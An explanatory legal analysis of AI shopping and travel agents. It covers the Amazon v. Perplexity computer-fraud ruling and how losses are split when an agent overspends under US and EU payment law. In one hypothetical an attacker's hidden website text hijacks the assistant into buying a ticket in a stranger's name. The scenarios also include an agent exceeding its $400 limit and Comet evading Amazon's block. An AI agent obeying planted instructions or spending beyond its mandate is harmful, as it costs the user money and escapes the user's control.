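Amazon also failed to convince the court that it urgently needed an injunction. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best product or price for a customer, but the judges considered this harm abstract and thought customers would blame the Assistant. They also found little evidence of a cybersecurity risk.

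### The precedent of Facebook v. Power Ventures

Judge Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that combined a person's accounts on several social networks. With users' permission, it collected data from Facebook and had promotional messages sent to their friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses. The court held that Power had broken the CFAA by continuing after the letter, even though users had agreed. It compared Power to someone who has a friend's key and permission to open a safe deposit box but has been thrown out of the bank for carrying a shotgun.

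The appeals court distinguished Amazon's case from *Power Ventures* for two reasons, although both defendants had users' permission but not the site's. First, the judges in *Power Ventures* mostly discussed authorization and assumed that Power had accessed Facebook's computers. Second, Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine first.

The court also considered a lower court's decision in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, about a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to users. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that the court thought the Assistant did more than the extension, but that the company's servers didn't contact the website's directly in either case.

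*Power Ventures* remains the law in the Ninth Circuit. If a site has told a company to stay out, the company still can't rely on its users' permission to access the site from its own computers.

### Agents that run on a company's servers

The judges limited their ruling to the Assistant's use of Amazon and wrote that they did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Cooley expects that more autonomy, more control by the company or direct contact between servers could change the result. For Dana's trip, the ruling might apply like this:

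| Arrangement | Computer that contacts the airline | Position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant runs in the browser on Dana's laptop | Dana's | Close to Comet, so a claim against the travel company would probably fail |
| The assistant runs in a cloud browser | The travel company's | Closer to *Power Ventures*, especially if the airline has told the company to stop |
| The search agent calls the MCP server with a valid token | The search company's | The search company probably accesses the server, but the token is evidence that the airline allowed it |

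Greater autonomy also makes it harder to say who is using the agent. If Dana tells the assistant to book one flight today, we would naturally say she is using a tool. If she tells it in January to handle all her travel this year, that description is less convincing for a purchase in October. But the Ninth Circuit's third step would still apply, because the agent still isn't a person. A court would have to decide whether the travel company had become the one using it.

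The ruling also gives developers an incentive to run agents in the user's own browser rather than in the cloud, because this reduces their risk under the CFAA, even though it makes the agents harder to identify.

### Should users or sites choose the tools?

Amazon's best argument is that it needs to know who is using its store. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A logged-in agent can see a customer's address and order history and spend the customer's money. If a popular agent has a security flaw, Amazon may need to block it without locking out customers, which is difficult if the agent looks like an ordinary browser. Amazon's complaint, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), said that Perplexity's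 trespass was no less unlawful because it used "code rather than a lockpick".

Perplexity's best argument is that customers may choose how they use their own accounts. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), the company said Comet keeps customers' Amazon credentials on their own devices, never on Perplexity's servers. It also accused Amazon of protecting the money it makes from advertising and from persuading shoppers to buy more.

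The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), EFF and allies including Mozilla warned against giving companies a veto over how people use public web pages. They pointed out that anyone can view most Amazon product pages without logging in, and argued that the threat of criminal liability would discourage useful tools and weaken competition. After the ruling, EFF said that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully smaller innovators.

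EFF's argument is strongest for public pages and tools that compare prices. It is weaker for purchases inside an account, where a mistake can cost the customer money and Amazon has to handle the return. Amazon's case for requiring agents to identify themselves is stronger than its case for banning them. If an agent identifies itself, Amazon can limit the agent's requests or ask the customer to confirm a purchase. But Amazon could also use that information to exclude a competitor.

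### Amazon's next steps

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to reconsider its ruling. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026), Amazon argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful AI agents. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on 10 September. The case returned to the district court, where Amazon could still try to prove its claims because the appeals court had only assessed its chances on the evidence so far.

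On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, saying that the activity of Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges. If Amazon could show that those servers contacted its site directly, that would undermine the second step of the court's reasoning.

That weekend, Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Constantin reports that Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that continued access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage, so it can't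 see them.

### What can a site still do?

The appeals court noted that its decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms for users. A site that objects to agents has several options:

| Option | Main difficulty | How far courts have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Block the agent | The agent may look like an ordinary customer | Needs no lawsuit |
| Close the user's account | The site loses a customer, who may not know the rule | Depends on the account's terms and consumer law |
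| Sue the user for breach of contract | The site must prove notice and, for damages, a loss | Familiar for people, largely untested for agents |
| Sue the operator for breach of contract | The operator may never have agreed to the terms | Has worked against scrapers, largely untested for shopping agents |
| Sue the operator for leading users to break their contracts | The site must show that the operator knew of the contracts and caused the breach | The Ninth Circuit didn't address it |
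| Sue for trespass to chattels, meaning interference with someone's property | California requires harm to the computer system | Old theory, unsettled for agents |
| Sue under the copyright law against bypassing technical locks | The lock must protect copyrighted material | The Ninth Circuit didn't address it |

Blocking an agent is the quickest response, but Comet's update shows that a block may not last long. A block can still help the site in court, because a company that deliberately gets around it can hardly claim it thought it had permission.

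The dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that scraped LinkedIn's public profiles, gives some support to contract claims against operators. The Ninth Circuit ruled in hiQ's favour on the CFAA in 2022, but the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. Ropes & Gray report that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction. An agent's maker may have a better defence than hiQ did if it has no account with the site.

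In comments on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman recalls that in 2007 Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped brokers grab scarce tickets. Goldman thinks courts may now examine how much an agent's maker does for its users, and hold the maker responsible beyond some limit that nobody has yet defined.

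An airline suing under the CFAA must also meet the $5,000 loss requirement. In 2024, a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had violated the CFAA by having another company access parts of Ryanair's website. The judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair hadn't proved enough loss.

### When Dana's assistant breaks a rule she never saw

Suppose Dana opened her account with the airline in 2019. In June 2026, the airline changed its terms to ban customers from using AI agents. It posted the new terms on its website but didn't tell her. In December, the assistant uses the browser on her laptop to book a $380 flight.

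Dana has a good argument that the clause doesn't bind her. In a 2007 case involving the phone company Talk America, the Ninth Circuit held that customers don't have to keep checking a website to see whether their contract has changed. But if the assistant clicked "I accept the updated terms" on the way to checkout, the airline could rely on section 14. Dana would then have to argue that the notice was too obscure, or that accepting new terms went beyond what she asked the assistant to do.

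Even if the clause binds her, the airline would gain little by suing. It sold a seat at its normal price, so it might have lost no more than the sale of a seat upgrade she would have bought if she had seen the advertisement. Closing her account would be cheaper for the airline and could hurt her more, especially if she lost her loyalty points. The clause might also let the airline cancel the ticket, depending on its wording and on consumer law. Whether she could recover the $380 depends partly on payment rules.

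Dana probably hasn't committed computer fraud. Under *Power Ventures*, breaking a site's terms isn't enough by itself to violate the CFAA. Her position would be less certain if the airline wrote to her personally, told her to stop using the agent and blocked it, and she then helped it get back in. Goldman asks whether sites might bring such claims against users now that the Ninth Circuit has identified users as the ones who access the site.

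A CFAA claim against the travel company would probably fail in the Ninth Circuit, because the company never agreed to the airline's customer terms and the assistant ran on Dana's laptop. The airline would do better to send the company a letter that includes the clause. If the company then kept encouraging customers to book on the airline's site with the assistant, the airline could argue that the company was knowingly leading them to break their contracts.

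The airline could avoid much of this uncertainty by putting its rules where a person will see them. If the assistant connects through OAuth, the airline can state on the consent page which uses it allows, and Dana can agree to them herself. The airline can also require the travel company to accept separate terms before giving it an API key or approving its client. If an employer approves access for its staff, the airline should get the employer's agreement instead.

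## Who pays when an agent spends too much?

In the United States, the person whose account the agent used usually pays first. Whether they get the money back depends on why the agent overspent, how it paid and what they can prove.

Suppose Dana allowed the travel assistant to spend $400 and it bought a $640 return ticket. This could have happened in at least four ways:

1. Her instruction was vague. She asked for "flights to Denver and back for at most $400", and the assistant took this to mean $400 for each flight. It bought two at $320.
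2. The assistant made a mistake. She said "$400 in total", and it bought the same two flights anyway.
3. An attacker hijacked the assistant. Hidden text on a website led it to buy a $640 ticket in a stranger's name.
4. The airline's page was misleading. It showed a price of $390 until the last step and then added $250 in fees, which the assistant accepted.

Her loss varies too. If she could have bought a return ticket for $390, she overpaid by $250. If every ticket cost more than $400, she wouldn't have bought one, so she lost $640 minus whatever the trip is worth to her. If the ticket is in a stranger's name, she lost the full $640.

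The quickest remedy is to cancel. Airlines selling tickets in the US must either hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or let customers cancel within 24 hours of booking for a full refund, but only if the flight is at least seven days away. If the assistant buys the ticket on 5 December for a flight on 11 December, this rule doesn't protect Dana because the flight is only six days away.

### Actual and apparent authority

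If Dana had hired a human travel agent, agency law would determine whether she had to pay the airline. An agent has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on what the principal has told them. An agent has apparent authority if something the principal said or did leads the other party to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal.

A human agent who heard "flights for at most $400" might reasonably have taken that to mean $400 each, and would then have had actual authority to spend $640. A careful agent would have asked, since one reading allows twice as much spending as the other. An agent who heard "$400 in total" would have had no such authority. But if Dana had told the airline that this agent made her bookings, and hadn't mentioned a limit, she would probably still owe the airline $640. She could then try to recover her loss from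 the agent for disobeying her.

The assistant isn't an agent in this legal sense. A legal agent agrees to act for the principal and owes duties such as loyalty and obedience, but a program can't owe duties or pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. This could leave Dana worse off than if she had hired a person. She could argue that a human agent had exceeded their authority, but if the assistant is only her tool, the airline can argue that its purchase is hers, whatever she told it.

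Courts may borrow the idea of apparent authority anyway, so who pays may depend on whether the airline was told about Dana's spending limit. A token that permits bookings and contains no price limit gives the airline good reason to think she allowed the $640 booking. If the airline had received a mandate with a $400 limit, it could hardly claim to have believed that.

The travel company, unlike its software, can be Dana's legal agent. She would have to show that it agreed to act on her behalf and under her control, which its terms of service may deny. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, says that legal agents must typically disclose divided loyalties and get the principal's consent. If the company was Dana's agent and steered her to the $640 ticket for a secret commission, she could claim that it broke this duty.

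### Errors in automated transactions

Under section 10 of UETA, the model law on electronic contracts, a person can sometimes undo a mistake they made while dealing with a seller's automated system, such as ordering ten tickets instead of one. This applies only if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also tell the seller promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. The seller can't remove this right in its terms.

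The rule probably doesn't help Dana, because it covers errors an individual makes while dealing with the other side's system, and she never dealt with the airline's system herself. Under UETA's commentary, a mistake by an electronic agent is a system error governed by other rules. Many sites also show a "review your booking" page before payment, which a court could treat as a chance to correct the error even if only the assistant read it.

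Another part of section 10 might help more. It applies when two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it. The party that followed it can avoid the effect of any error the other would have caught by following it too. Suppose the airline had agreed to compare every agent's booking with the customer's mandate but skipped the check. Dana could argue that she isn't bound by the $640 booking. However, the section covers errors in a transmission between the parties, and a court might not count a bad decision by her own software as one.

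If section 10 doesn't settle the matter, the general law of mistake applies. A buyer can usually get out of a contract over their own mistake only if the seller caused it or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An airline has no reason to suspect that a $640 booking is a mistake. But if its page hid $250 in fees, it caused the mistake. US rules also require airlines to include mandatory taxes and fees in the fares they advertise, so Dana could complain about the page even though only her assistant saw it.

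### Debit cards and bank transfers

Whether Dana's bank must give the money back is a separate question from whether she owes the airline. For debit cards and electronic transfers from a bank account, the main US rules are the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it. When a thief uses a stolen card, the customer loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and at most $500 if they take longer. If they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, they can lose everything the thief takes after those 60 days. The bank has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorised.

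A transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the customer made it without actual authority and the customer did not benefit from it. The Consumer Bankers Association's paper states the benefit test backwards. If Dana takes the $640 flight, she will have benefited from the payment and will find it hard to call it unauthorised.

Regulation E also excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave an "access device", such as a card or a password. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the customer gave them. The customer is fully liable for that person's transfers until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. So if Dana lent her brother her debit card and told him to spend no more than $400, but he spent $640, she would have no claim against the bank.

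It is unclear whether software counts as such a person. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so the assistant itself isn't one. This seems to help Dana, because the exclusion covers only a person to whom she gave the device. But she probably loses anyway, because an unauthorised transfer also has to come from a person other than the customer. If the assistant is her tool, she made the transfer herself and was never protected. If the travel company made it, the company is a person to whom she gave access, so the exclusion applies.

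Dana has a better argument if someone hijacked the assistant. The attacker is a person who had no authority and never received her card or password. The commentary also treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person making it got the access device through fraud or robbery. The bank could reply that the attacker only wrote some text, and that the assistant made the payment with access she had given it. No court or regulator appears to have tested how the commentary applies to AI agents, according to a view cited in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), a Korean summary of US reporting.

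How the assistant paid may also matter. If Dana's card is saved in her airline account and the assistant has only a token for that account, she can argue that she never gave it an access device. The bank could answer that she allowed the airline to charge the card for any booking made through her account. Either way, she should immediately tell the bank to refuse further payments by the assistant, because the exclusion won't apply to payments made after she does.

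### Credit cards

Under Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. The card networks promise that cardholders will owe nothing. But use counts as authorised if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which includes cases where they only seemed to have permission.

In *Martin v. American Express*, a 1978 Alabama case with facts much like Dana's, a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The appeals court held that this wasn't unauthorised use, so the $50 cap didn't apply. A card issuer could make the same argument about an assistant that exceeded a $400 limit. Dana could answer that the associate was a person with a card in his hand, while the assistant is software with a fault she couldn't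 have known about.

Credit cards protect users better than debit cards when the merchant is at fault. A credit cardholder can dispute a charge for something the merchant didn't deliver as agreed, normally by writing to the issuer within 60 days of the statement. A cardholder with a claim against the merchant can also refuse to pay the issuer, although limits apply to the amount and the merchant's location. Federal law gives debit card users no equivalent right, so they depend more on the card networks' own rules for chargebacks, or payment reversals.

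For Dana's ticket, the likely results are:

| Cause | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction | Dana probably pays | Dana probably pays |
| Assistant's mistake | Dana probably pays, because the assistant seemed to have authority | Dana probably pays, because she gave it access |
| Hijacked assistant | She has a reasonable case for a refund | She has a reasonable case, but the bank may point to the access she gave |
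| Misleading page | She can dispute the charge with the card issuer | She depends mainly on the airline and the card network |

An agent may also choose a payment method with less protection. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may use new systems that lack the card networks' guarantees, such as stablecoins (digital currencies designed to keep a steady value). Banks and card companies have a reason to raise this concern, since they would lose business to such systems, but the risk is real. If the assistant accepted a $10 discount for paying in stablecoins, Dana might lose the right to dispute the other $630.

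### Payment law in the EU

The EU's second Payment Services Directive starts from similar principles. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most €50 of the loss from a stolen card unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A record that someone used the card correctly isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer consented.

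Unlike the US, the EU requires customers to pass a two-part check, such as a password and a fingerprint, for most online payments, and the approval must be tied to the exact amount and payee. If Dana's bank asks her to approve €640, she has a chance to notice that the amount is too high. If she approves it anyway, she will find it hard to claim later that she allowed only €400.

The other difference is that companies generally need a licence to start payments from customers' bank accounts. If a payment through such a company is unauthorised, the customer's bank refunds the customer and can then recover the money from the company if the company was at fault. The customer doesn't have to work out which of them to pursue. But this refund covers only unauthorised payments, and the directive has no specific rule for software that misunderstands an instruction. A bank might also argue that a customer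 who gave a password to an unlicensed agent was grossly negligent.

EU customers can also get a refund if they approved a card payment without knowing the exact amount and the merchant charged more than they could reasonably have expected. This could help if a car-hire company added charges after Dana returned the car. It wouldn't cover the ticket if the assistant accepted a stated price of €640.

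### Banks shut out other companies' agents

In October 2026, three of the largest US banks restricted outside agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase said it would block them from customers' accounts until it had built its own protective tools, because thousands of "rogue agents" might try to get in. Citi said it didn't allow outside agents to log in or make transactions, though some approved services could still read account information. Bank of America said it would limit agents' access to deposits while it worked out who was liable for the payments they authorise, and it wanted a human to approve any money leaving an account.

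The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent like Muse, the assistant Meta had launched in September, could move a customer's idle cash to wherever it earns the most. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment company Apollo that puts the average interest rate on US checking accounts at 0.1% and the rates agents could find at 3.3% to 5%. A balance of $10,000 would earn $10 a year at the average rate and at least $330 at the rates agents could find.

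JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. According to the report, paying 3% on all of it would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. The real cost would probably be lower, since customers would leave some of that money where it is to pay bills. Still, the sum is large enough that the banks' safety arguments deserve some scepticism. A bank that worried only about mistaken payments could let agents move money between a customer's own accounts, or ask the customer to confirm each transfer. But a bank that has to refund hijacked payments has a good reason to limit who can make them.

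### The new account terms

Several banks also changed their terms to make customers responsible for what agents do. JPMorgan Chase had done this before it announced its block. Its *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), dated 18 March, stated that the bank would treat an agent's instructions as if the customer had given them personally. The customer must monitor the agent and is responsible if it misunderstands an instruction or exceeds its authority.

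In November, Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement that advises customers not to use outside agents. Citi goes further than JPMorgan Chase on stolen passwords. If a customer gives an agent their login details and these leak, Citi will treat whatever anyone does with them as authorised by the customer. Citi also says it has no duty to investigate whether an agent followed instructions. The section doesn't apply to AI tools that Citi itself provides.

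Other banks followed. 송 reports that PNC changed its terms on 18 November and that Citizens emailed customers a similar warning that week. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that, from 24 November, the bank may treat requests from an AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking* instead allows agents, from 14 January 2027, only through connection methods the bank has approved in writing.

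Citi bans agents and also sets rules for losses they cause. The rules are useful because an agent that operates the customer's own browser can look like the customer, so some will get past the ban.

These terms may not cover Dana's ticket. Citi's section applies to agents that use its website or app, but the assistant never logs in to Citi if it pays the airline with a saved Citi card. JPMorgan Chase's agreement is worded more broadly, because the "sensitive information" that customers must protect includes card numbers. But if it directly conflicts with the customer's separate card agreement, the card agreement normally prevails.

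The terms also can't override federal law. Customers can't sign away their protections under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and the official commentary on Regulation E doesn't allow banks to increase a customer's liability because the customer was careless. If a payment by a hijacker is unauthorised under the Act, a contract that calls it authorised doesn't change that. Citi's section makes an exception for "applicable law", and JPMorgan Chase's agreement limits the bank's liability only as far as the law permits. The terms probably make the most difference where the law is unclear, because a customer who reads that every action by an agent is authorised may not file a claim.

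Customers who have a dispute with their bank may have to use arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. JPMorgan Chase's agreement requires arbitration if either side asks for it and bans class actions, but it allows cases in small claims court. Customers can opt out of arbitration within 60 days of accepting the agreement. NCLC's *Bank of America Customers Should Opt-out and Consider Changing Banks* (2026), an alert from a consumer law group, reports that Bank of America added an arbitration clause to its online banking terms in the spring.

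### Regulators take an interest

Regulators had paid little attention to agents' payments before the autumn. Pape (2026) writes in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies spent the year leaving AI agents out of their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to address them. New York was an early exception. In June, the state's acting financial superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, said the regulator wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as people adopted AI, according to Pizzolato (2026) in *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*.

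Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions in October, but also thought the law might need clarifying. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether the banks' new liability policies were unfair to customers. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was looking into the same question. It is consistent for a regulator to want banks to keep risky software out and to object when customers have to bear the losses from software that gets in.

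### Metered API and cloud bills

An agent can also overspend without buying anything. Many APIs and cloud services charge for each request or each minute of computing time, and an agent that gets stuck in a loop can make requests all night. The account's contract usually determines who pays, and it typically makes the account holder responsible for any use of their credentials by their own programs, even faulty ones, and often for use by a thief.

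Suppose the search company pays 2 cents for each query to a fare database, and one of its agents starts repeating the same query 10 times a second. That costs $720 an hour, so if nobody notices for eight hours, the bill is $5,760. The search company owes this to the database provider, and can pass it on to the travel company or Dana only if its contracts with them allow it. But if Dana runs an assistant on her own computer with her own API key, she owes the bill because she is the account holder.

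Disputing the card payment wouldn't necessarily help, because reversing a payment doesn't cancel the debt behind it. The provider could close the account and sue for the money.

A spending cap helps only if it actually stops the requests. Many budget settings just send an email when spending reaches a certain level, which does nothing if the engineer is asleep. With a hard cap of $400, the faulty agent would stop after about 33 minutes. The provider may count usage with a delay, however, and the possible overshoot is:

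spending rate × delay

The agent could spend another $180 during a 15-minute delay, for a total of $580. The contract should therefore state who pays for spending above the cap. Prepaid credit works much like a hard cap, unless the account tops up automatically.

If the search company's 5,000 instances share one account-wide cap, a single faulty instance can use up the budget and stop the rest. Separate caps for each instance would confine the damage to one customer's search, though the company would still want an overall cap in case many instances malfunctioned at once.

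### What mandates and logs can prove

In a dispute over the $640 ticket, both sides need evidence of how much Dana allowed. A mandate she signed with her own key is the best evidence of her limit, because neither the travel company nor the airline can change it afterwards. If the mandate sets a $400 limit and a company accepted a $640 payment under it, that company will find it hard to blame her. If the travel company signed on her behalf, she may need other evidence that the mandate matches what she allowed.

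A mandate can also count against Dana. If she approved a $700 limit without reading it, the signed record supports the airline. The mandate wouldn't settle the argument over "flights for at most $400" unless it stated whether the limit applied to each flight or to the total for both. Her chat with the assistant might help, but the travel company usually keeps it, so it would help to save her own copy in case the company deletes or edits it.

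Each of the four causes leaves different traces. The chat can show whether the cause was a vague instruction or a mistake. Proving a hijack requires a saved copy of the web pages the assistant read, since the attacker may have removed the hidden text. To prove that the airline's page was misleading, Dana needs a copy of the page as the assistant saw it, such as a timestamped screenshot. The airline's logs won't show which cause it was.

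Missing evidence hurts whoever has the burden of proof. Under Regulation E, the bank must investigate a reported error and prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, even if its terms disclaim any duty to investigate an agent. But the bank may be able to rely on the access-device exclusion just by proving that Dana gave the assistant her password. In a claim against the travel company, Dana would normally have to prove that it broke its contract or acted carelessly, and most of the evidence would be on the company's computers.

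### Who should bear the loss?

The banks' terms put the loss on the customer. The best argument for this is that Dana chose the assistant, gave it instructions and can stop using it. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank, by contrast, may know what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. If banks refunded every purchase a customer regretted, some customers would blame their agents for ordinary changes of mind. But Dana can't inspect the assistant's software or fix it, so making her pay does little to prevent the next mistake.

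At the same panel discussion in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This seems right when the instruction was clear. The travel company can test the assistant, add a check that blocks any payment above $400 and spread the cost of the remaining mistakes across all its customers. The argument is less convincing when the instruction was vague or the airline hid a fee. The rule would also need insurance to cover losses that a small provider could not pay.

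Under current law, Dana would have trouble making the provider pay. Product liability mainly covers injuries and damage to property, not the cost of an expensive ticket. For negligence, she would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk of harm to others. A company that tested its assistant thoroughly could owe nothing even if the assistant still overspent occasionally.

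One argument for making banks pay is that people might trust agents sooner if their money were protected. The Consumer Bankers Association itself credits the 1978 Act with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. Banks would have more reason to offer a similar guarantee for agents if they could see the customer's mandate, because they could then refuse a $640 payment instead of refunding it. The association doubts that new laws are necessary and suggests that the industry write its own rules, as the card networks did.

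American Express has already offered its own protection for purchases by agents. It is well placed to do this because it runs its card network and issues many of the cards, so it can set terms for both merchants and cardholders. How much any such promise helps Dana depends on whether it covers the agent she uses, and whether it covers purchases that result from vague instructions as well as clear mistakes.

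Merchants should pay when their pages cause the problem, or when they accept a purchase that breaks a mandate they received. Otherwise the airline has a good defence, because it sold a seat at its normal price in response to a valid request. The airline may still be able to help at the lowest cost, because it can resell a seat that Dana gives up several days before the flight.

For small losses, who pays first matters a great deal. Dana is unlikely to start an arbitration over $250, and the Consumer Bankers Association reports that participants at its symposium doubted that many consumers would bring small claims against agent providers. If she has to pay first and recover the money later, she will often just bear the loss. If her bank had to refund her first and then claim the money from the travel company, as EU banks can from licensed payment companies, the bank could pursue thousands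 of such claims together.
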